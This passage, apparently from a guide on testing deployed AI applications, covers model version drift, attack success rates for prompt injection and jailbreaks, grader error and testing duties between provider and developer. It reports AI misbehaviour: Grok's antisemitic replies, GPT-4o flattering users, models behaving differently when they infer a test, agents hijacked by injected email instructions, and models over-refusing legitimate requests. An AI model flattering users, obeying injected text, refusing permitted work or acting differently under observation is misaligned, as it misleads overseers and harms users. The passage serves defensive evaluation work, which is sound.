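Customers need published information from the provider to match a model card to the model they are paying for. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers on 29 questions about their public documents and APIs, and seven hosting companies on four other questions. The providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

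| What the provider makes public | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that developers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on how the behaviour of existing models has changed | 3 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
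| A way to verify that the system being served is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic is the partial exception in the second-to-last row. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 identifies the final released snapshot as the one tested, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but they can't tell from the card whether that snapshot produced the results.

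Even an exact model name would not let a customer verify what is running. The provider supplies the name returned with each reply, and customers have no public way to check the weights, system prompt and filters behind it. Outsiders who try to find out by testing may also face contract terms that restrict benchmarking.

The scores measure what outsiders can see, so a provider with a low score may still keep careful records internally. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently. A second rater might have decided borderline cases differently. The zero for verification seems more reliable, because the researchers searched the providers' documents and archived pages for counterevidence.

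DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the API alias deepseek-chat over nineteen months. A developer who put that name into a product in May 2024 and never edited the code would have used a succession of models. Customers could have followed the changes through DeepSeek's release notes, but anyone who tested once and then relied on the name would have missed them.

How a model is served also depends on the host. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses that it runs gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, in a compressed number format, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. Safety can also differ between routes to a model with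 the same name. *The name is not the model* compared two such routes. On one, about one refusal in ten cited a "strict refusal" rule that was not in the logged system prompt, while no refusal on the other cited it. A customer could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer had added it.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined the documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) and likewise found none that let outsiders trace a safety test all the way to the system in use. The study also ran four small probes, which looked at replies that redirect a user without refusing, differences between servers running DeepSeek V3, differences between languages on a single deployment, and repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove random variation. Behaviour could vary in each of these respects, but the researchers could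 not trace the variation to a cause because no public record tied the replies to a tested version.

Replicate, a hosting service, already offers a partial solution. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes if the files do. A tester who records the hash can later check that the files are the same. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that the obstacle to such checks on other hosts is a choice about disclosure, not a technical limit.

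### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI apologised later that week and blamed an update to the code around the model.

xAI's full statement, which the Dutch-language site *Groks instructies* reproduces, describes two rounds of testing before a new model goes live. Staff first test the model alone. They then connect it to the bot on X, with the bot's own system prompt and tools, and test and red-team the whole product. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, however, a change to code upstream of the bot added a set of old instructions to the model's input. The model itself stayed the same, and xAI's other Grok services were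 unaffected. The company switched the bot off at 3:13 the next afternoon, roughly 16 hours after the change.

To find the cause, xAI's staff removed parts of the added instructions and compared the results. They blamed three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "politically correct" people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Matching the user's tone might do no harm on a cooking forum, but on X the post could be a racist rant, and xAI found that Grok then went along with the thread when it should have refused. After deleting the instructions, the company reran the threads that had set off the replies.

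This is the company's own explanation, and it may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had edited Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about bluntness had never appeared in the prompts xAI published, so anyone who used them to work out Grok's configuration would have got it wrong. In coverage carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the historian Angus Johnston disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, and Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

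Users made matters worse. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) described neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and xAI said it switched the bot off because of increased abuse. The product also faced more hostile users than usual within a day of a configuration change.

Changes to Grok's system prompt had already caused problems twice that year. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, without asking anyone to confirm the change, according to Fortune (2025). 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounted how, in May, Grok replied to a question about a baseball player's statistics by talking about "white genocide", after what xAI called an unauthorised modification of the prompt. One person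 can edit a system prompt in a minute, and both edits reached the public without the checks that xAI says it applies to a new model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated the weights of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version did well in the company's tests. But the update made the model markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

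OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, it could tell from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, a stopgap that reduced much of the harm even though the fault was in the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. In its early assessment, the company thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately might not have revealed this.

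Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard sets of test questions, had experts talk to the model, and gave the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions. The test results were good and the users liked the model. Some of the experts thought it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The user trial may have been misleading, because users are likely to approve of a model that has learned to please people.

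OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and allowing problems with a model's general behaviour to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle.

Better test coverage would help with the next such update, but someone has to think of a fault before writing a test for it. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper that OpenAI published, proposes a broader check, in which developers simulate the new model's deployment as realistically as possible to reveal unexpected behaviour before release. The paper notes that safety tests often use handcrafted or hostile prompts, which may not resemble ordinary use, and that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. Past results for the old version cannot replace testing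 the new one. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, from theory and experiments, that tests of a model's visible replies cannot reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update.

### Detecting a change

The travel company can't inspect the provider's servers, but it can make changes easier to notice. Its developers should first pin a snapshot instead of calling an alias, so that the model changes only when they choose. The provider can still change its filters or routing, and providers eventually retire old snapshots.

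Developers should also include the host and the versions of the filters and documents in the configuration they record with each test result. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a way to keep track of filter versions. Once a filter version is in use, nobody can change it, and each update is added as a new version alongside the old one. Developers can try the new version on live traffic in the background, move customers to it gradually, and return to the old version immediately if the new one fails.

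The travel company should save the complete text that reaches the model for some test requests, and compare it after each release. A copy of the system prompt file is not enough. Judging by xAI's account, Grok's prompt file could have been correct on 7 July while code elsewhere added the old instructions to the model's input.

Finally, the developers can rerun a fixed set of requests and compare the outcomes. Abbas and colleagues define a drift statistic for this purpose:

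D(t, t+1) = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x))

Here x is a request drawn from those the product receives, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome for the same request. Developers estimate it by running both versions on a fixed set of requests and calculating the share for which the type of outcome changes.

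Suppose the travel company sends the same 200 requests to the March and June versions of its application. Each row of the table below covers the requests that the March version handled in a particular way and shows how the June version handled them.

| March outcome | June: answers | June: declines | June: passes to employee | June: refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (90) | 88 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
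| Declines (40) | 2 | 35 | 0 | 3 |
| Passes to employee (30) | 0 | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| Refunds (40) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 37 |

Thirteen requests changed outcome, so D = 13/200, or 6.5 percent. The totals would not have shown this, because the June version answered 90 requests, declined 40, passed on 30 and refunded 40, just as the March version did. The developers now have 13 cases to read. The most urgent are the three refunds that the March version declined, since the policy may forbid them. The three requests that now go to an employee may only cause a delay. Abbas and colleagues note that drift is not a failure in itself, because an update can also correct mistakes.

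Some of the drift may be chance. If the assistant refunds a borderline claim in 10 percent of runs and declines it in the rest, two runs of the same version will disagree on that claim 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of the time. The developers can measure this background rate across all the tests by running the March version twice. If eight outcomes differ between those runs, the rate is 4 percent, and much of the 6.5 percent may be noise. Settings that reduce randomness help, but they don't guarantee that the provider is still serving the same snapshot.

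The statistic also does not measure what an answer contains. If the June version gives customers a 60-day deadline for filing a claim when the policy allows 30, that still counts as answering. The sycophantic GPT-4o would probably have shown very little drift on this measure, because it answered the same questions and only the content of its answers got worse. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answers for correctness as well.

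The developers can find the cause of a change by restoring one part of the March configuration at a time. If the three extra refunds disappear when they restore the old system prompt, the line about friendlier replies probably caused them. They can also run the requests once with a saved copy of the March documents and once with the current ones, which separates the effect of a new policy from that of a new model. Abbas and colleagues would add fresh requests each time, because fixed requests don't cover new customer questions or attackers' new wordings.

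### Deciding when a change is large enough

AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, often require disclosure or a new evaluation after a "material" or "substantial" change, but rarely define such a change by how the system behaves. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for providers. The last column of the table adapts them to the travel company.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider would have to do | A version for the travel company |
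|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full | Repeat all safety tests before release |
| Drift | Behaviour on a large set of fixed prompts moves past a set threshold | Update the documentation | Read every changed case and update the test record |
| Component | Any change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing allowance or tokenizer (the program that cuts text into word fragments) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period | Log the change and rerun the tests it could affect |

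The numerical thresholds in the proposal are only illustrations, and someone would have to decide which behaviours matter and how much change is too much. A refund assistant, for example, probably needs a lower threshold for new refunds than for new refusals.

The GPT-4o update might not have set off the capability trigger, since a model can start flattering users without gaining a dangerous ability or refusing less. The drift trigger would have been more likely to catch the change, if it compared the wording of replies and the prompts included requests for personal advice. The component trigger fits the Grok case exactly, but xAI described the added instructions as unintended. A log that employees fill in by hand would have missed them, but an automatic comparison of the model's full input could have raised an alarm before midnight.

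Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider that knows the prompts could make its model behave well on them while it drifts on others, which would keep the measured change below the threshold. They suggest changing the prompts regularly and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but expect this only to reduce the problem. The travel company could also tune its application to its tests without meaning to. If a developer keeps adjusting the system prompt until all 200 requests come out right, the score will partly reflect how well the prompt fits those particular requests. To check for this, a colleague could keep another 50 requests that the developer never sees.

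## How to measure attack success and compare versions

The travel company's developers attack two versions of their assistant and succeed 2 percent of the time against the March version and 4 percent against the June version. The June version may be twice as easy to attack, but the June tester may also have tried harder, the grader may have misread the new, friendlier replies, or the difference may be luck. The developers can't use the drift statistic to tell which explanation is right, because it only measures how often the two versions handle a request differently.

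### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of chances to succeed, and the tester has to define both. A success against the travel assistant could mean the model requests a wrongful refund, or that the refund tool pays one. If the developers count payments in March and requests in June, the rate may rise even though the assistant has not changed.

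The choice of denominator can matter even more. In spring 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplace scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports more than 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 3.4 percent. The paper gives an average success rate of 12.7 percent because it divides by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. Counted by target behaviour, such as disclosing another patient's medical records, the rate was 100 percent, because attackers got every model to produce every behaviour.

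Success rates by attempt and by scenario can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added its injection detectors to Claude Mythos 5 in coding tests, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The detectors probably didn't weaken anything, because with about 35 successes in 8,000 attempts, the number of scenarios broken depends heavily on chance.

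Some testers calculate the attack success rate using only the attacks that the model encountered. Anthropic did this in its browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, because models take different routes through a website and may never open the page with the injection. This is a fair way to compare how models respond to an injection, though a customer is just as safe when the assistant never opens the page as when it resists the injection.

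The tester must also describe the attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes between an ordinary user, an adaptive attacker and someone who controls only outside content, such as an email or a web page.

A usable definition for the travel assistant would be the share of 40 refund scenarios in which the tool pays a sum that the policy forbids, within ten attempts by an attacker who reads every reply. In general, for S scenarios and k attempts at each,

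ASR(k) = (1/S) × Σᵢ P(at least one success in k attempts at scenario i).

If the attack is a fixed text, the developers can estimate its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries from any larger number of runs. Suppose the attack succeeds in two of 20 runs. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 runs, and 8,568 of them contain no success, so the chance of at least one success in five tries is about 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 45 percent. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, uses the same counting method to estimate the chance that all k trials succeed. The method does not work for an adaptive attacker, whose fifth attempt depends on the first four, so in that case the developers have to repeat the whole sequence of attempts.

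### One attempt, ten attempts and a hundred

Gray Swan turned the attacks from its competition into a benchmark, and Anthropic used it to test Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. Competing models did worse, with rates of up to 92 percent.

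If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 4.7 percent, the chance would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The reported rates are lower, and the last column of the table shows one way this can happen.

| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | All scenarios equally hard | 63% of scenarios at 7.5% per attempt, the rest at zero |
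|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

In the last column, a single attempt succeeds 4.7 percent of the time on average (0.63 × 7.5 percent). Repeated attempts soon succeed in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios but never in the others, so the success rate levels off at 63 percent.

Real scenarios are unlikely to fall into two such neat groups. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the general pattern for tasks that a model or an attacker tries repeatedly. For any one task, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average of that chance over many tasks shrinks much more slowly if enough of them have a very small chance of success per attempt, because those hard tasks account for most of the remaining failures.

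*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. It assumes that the success rates of individual harmful requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, when k is large, the share of requests for which all k attempts fail is close to C × k^(−α), where C and α depend on the curve. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts to within 2 percentage points on average, while a simple baseline was off by 12.

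For Opus 4.5, this kind of formula gives a more worrying forecast than the two-group model. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the share of unbroken scenarios fell from 66.4 to 37 percent. If another tenfold increase reduced it by the same factor, about 21 percent would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Under the two-group model, the share would stay at 37 percent. The three published averages aren't enough to tell which forecast is closer, but the results for each scenario would help. A fraudster can easily send a thousand emails, so the travel company should keep its own results by scenario.

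More attempts can also change which attack is most dangerous. Feng and colleagues found that the ADV-LLM method beat simple random changes to the prompt on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but the random changes had the higher success rate by the fifteenth. A developer who ranked the attacks by a single attempt would have missed that the random changes were more dangerous over repeated attempts.

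Few companies publish enough to check any of this. When VentureBeat compared documents from four developers in mid-2026, only Anthropic's showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link its model to other services.

Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because its newer models all did too well for the results to distinguish them. On the replacement, the attack success rate against Opus 5 is 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. Both the scenarios and the attacks are new, so the improvement since Opus 4.5 could be smaller or larger than the two sets of figures suggest.

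### What new attacks did to an old score

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was an early demonstration that it matters both to repeat attacks and to try new ones. It describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces where an agent doing an ordinary task comes across text that tells it to do something harmful. CAISI calls it hijacking when such a prompt injection succeeds.

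The model resisted the published attacks much better than its predecessor had. The strongest published attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random sample of the tasks in one workplace, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

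CAISI then took five harmful tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so here too some cases must have been much harder than others.

An average over such tasks also mixes trivial harms with serious ones. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email the user's five largest files to an outsider, delete the originals and send a ransom note. The second kind of attack succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it for that reason. The travel company needs one rate for replies that recommend a hotel's shuttle and another for replies that contain a stranger's itinerary.

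Later work covers more models and many more attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, though some far more often than others. The results are better evidence that every model has weaknesses than of how often a particular product will fail, because participants chose their own attacks and competed to find ones that worked.

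### Comparing like with like

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support their conclusions. It treats a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as a survival rate in a medical trial estimates patients' chances of survival. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and each test measures it accurately. The paper finds AI researchers making much the same mistake as someone who compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

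One well-known study reported that its jailbreak method succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests and an older method on 31 percent. But the researchers generated 392 replies to each request with the new method and selected the most promising one, while they generated only one reply with the older method. A request that succeeds only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the new method could have scored higher without being any better.

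Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests up to 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, with its randomness turned up. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests. The best jailbreak in a large published comparison had reached 88 percent against the same model, although a different grader scored it. Testers who report a sophisticated attack's success rate after many attempts should therefore also report the rate for plain repetition.

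Some of the test requests were not harmful. For example, the published comparison classed a request for tips on using adult dating apps as a violation of the providers' rules. A useful answer to that request therefore counts as a successful attack and raises the model's attack success rate.

Changing the attacker between tests can make a comparison of versions misleading. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran the same two kinds of attack on three of Anthropic's models, with 15,652 attempts against each. The success rate was 5.76 percent for Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent for Fable 5 and 8.19 percent for the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used the same program to write the attacks for the first two models, but had replaced it with a newer one by the time Fable 5.1 came out. The rate may have risen from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 because the model is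 easier to jailbreak or because the new attacker is better, as Franco acknowledges.

The travel company can avoid this by attacking both versions again whenever it improves its attacks. It should give the attacker the same number of attempts against each version and let the attacker adapt to each. If the attacker practised only on the March version, the June version has an advantage, because the attacker has not yet looked for the weaknesses specific to it.

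### When the grader is wrong

Suppose 1 percent of attacks on the travel assistant succeed, and the grader flags 90 percent of the successes but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe replies. Out of 1,000 attacks, 10 succeed and 990 get safe replies. The grader flags nine of the successes and about 20 of the safe replies, so the measured success rate is 2.9 percent, almost three times the true rate.

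Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If the true rate is r, the grader catches a share t of the successes and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe replies, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = t × r + f × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (reported rate − f) / (t − f) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of t and f. If the grader wrongly flags 2.5 percent of safe replies instead of 2, the formula gives a true rate of 0.4 percent for the same report. At 3 percent, it gives a negative number. Measuring f to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 safe replies that a person has already checked.

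When failures are rare, it takes less work to have an employee read the 29 flagged replies. She finds nine real successes and divides by 0.9, the share of successes the grader catches, to get an estimate of 10 in 1,000. To know that share, the developers have to measure how often the grader misses a success. A random sample of the other 971 replies would rarely include the one success the grader missed, so they should instead give the grader successful attacks from earlier tests and count how many it catches.

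A grader can also make one version look worse than another when they are equally safe. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader labels 80 percent of each system's replies correctly. It reports a success rate of 60 percent for one system and 46 percent for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The travel company's June version might have this problem if it now opens its refusals with "I'd love to help you get that money back" and the grader counts this as a promise.

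Franco's results show how large grader errors can be. A fast automatic scorer flagged apparent successes, and five models from different companies then judged them. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five agreed. For one attack method against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 15.5 percent of the apparent successes, so using the scorer alone would have given a success rate near 49 percent instead of 7.7 percent. For another method against Fable 5.1, the panel confirmed 93.8 percent. The judges also disagreed with one another, with one rating 20 percent of all the apparent successes harmful and another 66.5 percent.

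Judge models can agree and still be wrong, because they may all miss the same things. The travel company doesn't need them when the harm is an action, because the payment log shows whether the refund tool paid, and the policy usually makes clear whether it should have.

### How many trials are enough

If developers make 300 independent attacks and the true success rate is 1 percent, the probability that none succeeds is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Seeing no successes therefore rules out rates much above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not rates just below that. The 95 percent upper limit after n trials without a success is about 3/n, so Anthropic's zero successes in 129 browser scenarios are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

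Comparing two versions takes many more trials. The developers want to be able to detect a rise from 2 to 4 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80 percent chance of noticing the rise if it is real. The number of trials for each version is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With only 200 trials per version, the developers would detect the rise about one time in five. If they then reported no significant difference, a manager might easily conclude that the June version is as safe as the March one.

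The number of trials needed to compare two versions depends mostly on how much the attack success rate changes. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent takes about 3,800 trials per version, while a rise from 2 to 10 percent takes about 140. A small team can therefore catch a badly broken release, but it can rarely prove that two decent releases are equally safe.

These figures assume independent trials, but repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent. If the developers make 57 attempts at each of 20 scenarios, they have 1,140 attempts, but most of the attempts at an easily broken scenario may succeed. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 6.6, and the 1,140 attempts are equivalent to about 173 independent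 ones. Adding scenarios usually helps more than adding attempts.

Even large tests may not reliably detect small differences. Anthropic's 2025 browser tests used about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each combination of model and safeguards, but with up to 100 attempts per environment. In the computer-use tests of Opus 5 without extended thinking, the attack success rate was 0.43 percent with detectors and 0.39 percent without them. Anthropic treated the difference, one success in 2,800 attempts, as noise.

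The travel company can learn more from the same budget by running the same scenarios on both versions. Differences in scenario difficulty then largely cancel out, and the developers can concentrate on the scenarios where the results differ.

### False alarms in nightly tests

If the developers run a comparison every night, they will eventually get a false alarm. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each night, the probability of at least one in 30 nights is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 percent. After a few such months, people may stop reading the alerts.

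One remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold by 30 and raise the alarm only if a result would occur by chance less than 0.17 percent of the time. This keeps the probability of a false alarm during the month below 5 percent, but makes a real rise harder to detect without more trials.

A second run is often more practical. When a nightly test crosses the 5 percent threshold, the system repeats it with fresh trials and alerts someone only if the second result also crosses it. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, per night and about 7 percent per month. This adds one or two runs in a typical month. Requiring confirmation also makes the test less sensitive on any single night, but it can still catch a lasting fault the next night.

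This caution applies to changes in a rate. If the assistant shows a tester another customer's itinerary and the developers confirm this in the log, they don't need a significance test before fixing the fault.

### Why old attacks cannot measure new risk

If all 80 attacks in the travel company's regression set fail, the developers know that those 80 fixes still worked in the runs they made.

Developers cannot apply the 3/n rule to the regression set and conclude that fewer than 4 percent of future attacks will succeed, because the rule needs a random sample of the attacks the assistant will face. The regression set contains attacks they have already found and fixed, so its success rate should be near zero however many other weaknesses the assistant has. The success rate for new attacks can be much higher. In CAISI's tests it was 81 percent, compared with 11 percent for known attacks.

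Franco's results support this. Six fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or framing it as an encyclopedia article, succeeded in at most 0.17 percent of nearly 47,000 attempts per model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. An attacker that rewrote its prompts based on the models' replies succeeded in 8.5 percent of cases against Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent against Fable 5. A company that tested only the disguises would have concluded that both models were almost impossible to jailbreak.

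Attacks developed against an old version may also be too weak for its successor. In the competition that CAISI analysed, attacks that broke robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. If the travel company moves to a more robust model, most of its old attacks will probably fail, and it will learn little from them about the new model's own weaknesses.

To estimate the risk from new attacks, the developers need attacks that did not influence the fixes. They can ask a tester who has not seen the regression set to attack the assistant a fixed number of times, and record the success rate before adding any successful attacks to the set. That rate still depends on the tester's skill and budget, so a better attacker may succeed much more often.

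### Counting refusals of legitimate requests

An assistant that refuses every refund has a wrongful-refund rate of zero. Each attack test therefore needs a matching test of legitimate requests, run on the same configuration.

Franco's comparison of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 shows that a model can have a lower attack success rate because it answers fewer prompts. Under the strongest attack, Opus 4.8 replied to 91 percent of attempts and Fable 5 to 56 percent. Among the prompts each model answered, the attack succeeded about equally often, 10.1 percent of the time for Opus 4.8 and 9.7 percent for Fable 5. Not replying to a harmful request is a good defence, but these figures don't show whether Fable 5 also leaves unanswered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

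When Anthropic tested its models in Claude Code, it measured how often they refused malicious requests and how often they completed legitimate and borderline ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests (92.4 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for Opus 5) but completed fewer of the others (91.6 percent, compared with 99.8 percent). In 610 runs, that is about 52 failures to complete a request, compared with one for Opus 5. A company whose programmers test their own systems for weaknesses might well prefer Opus 5 despite its lower refusal rate.

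A model can refuse more malicious requests without doing worse on legitimate ones. With extra safety instructions and the file reminder that Anthropic later dropped, Opus 4.5 refused 97.4 percent of the malicious coding requests, up from 77.8 percent. Its success on legitimate and borderline requests also rose, from 93.1 to 96.5 percent.

For the travel assistant, the legitimate requests should include some that look suspicious: a customer who writes in capitals, one whose name is misspelt on the hotel bill, and one who forwards an email from the hotel that is full of instructions. Suppose a new filter cuts successful attacks from 4 to 1 percent but also lowers the share of valid claims that the assistant pays from 97 to 80 percent. With 1,000 valid claims a month, the assistant would fail to pay 200 customers instead of 30. If an employee picks up those cases within the hour, the company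 may accept the delay, but if the assistant just rejects the claims, the company has a new fault to fix.

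## What the model provider and the application developer must each test

When a tester gets the travel assistant to pay a fraudster, the travel company's developers can change the refund code the same afternoon, but only the model provider can retrain the model. The provider, however, has never seen the refund policy and doesn't know that the payment was wrong. It makes sense for each risk to be tested by the company that can recognise the failure and act on it.

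### Which company can find a failure and repair it

The provider is best placed to test for dangerous abilities. It has versions of the model without safety training, which customers can't buy. It can spend weeks testing whether the model would help someone build a weapon, and can delay the release if it would.

The developer knows which replies do harm in its own product. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), the team behind Checkmate, a service that checks suspicious messages for the public, worried that attackers would get it to label a scam as authentic. A general safety test is unlikely to cover this, because calling a message genuine is harmless in most other products.

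Goh and colleagues want developers to test their applications more, but they worry that this could shift the burden away from the companies that make the models. They therefore stress that application tests should complement the model maker's own, not replace them.

Some failures need information from both companies, and either may assume that the other has dealt with them.

| Failure | What each company is missing | Who can repair it |
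|---|---|---|
| The model obeys an order in a hotel's email | The provider doesn't know what the refund tool will pay, and the travel company doesn't know how the model learned to treat such orders | The provider can retrain the model. The travel company can restrict the tool much sooner |
| A new snapshot approves more refunds | The provider doesn't have the company's system prompt, and the company doesn't know what changed in the model | The company can return to the old snapshot while it is available. The provider can correct the new one |
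| The provider's filter blocks a harmless question | The provider doesn't know why the customer asked, and the company can't inspect the filter | The provider can adjust the filter. The company can pass the customer to an employee |
| The model gives in more easily in Italian | The provider may not have tested Italian, and the company may have only one employee who speaks it | The provider can improve the training. The company can require approval for the affected refunds |
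| A hosting company serves a compressed version | The provider tested a different version, and the host may not disclose the compression | The host can change what it serves. The company can change hosts |

For example, a biologist might ask a travel company's assistant whether she can carry a bacterial culture in her hand luggage, and the model provider's biology filter might block the question. The travel company would see only a strange reply to an ordinary question about luggage, and it could spend days editing its system prompt without effect.

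To fix a fault that the travel company reports, the provider needs the complete input that caused it. That input may contain a customer's emails and booking, so the company's developers should write a version with invented details and check that it still causes the fault. Even then, a provider with thousands of customers may not retrain a model to fix one company's refund problem. The travel company should therefore use its own code to limit the damage and not rely on the provider to improve the model.

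### Testing duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one set of testing duties for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. It calls the maker of either a "provider", so Anthropic is the provider of Claude and the travel company is the provider of its assistant.

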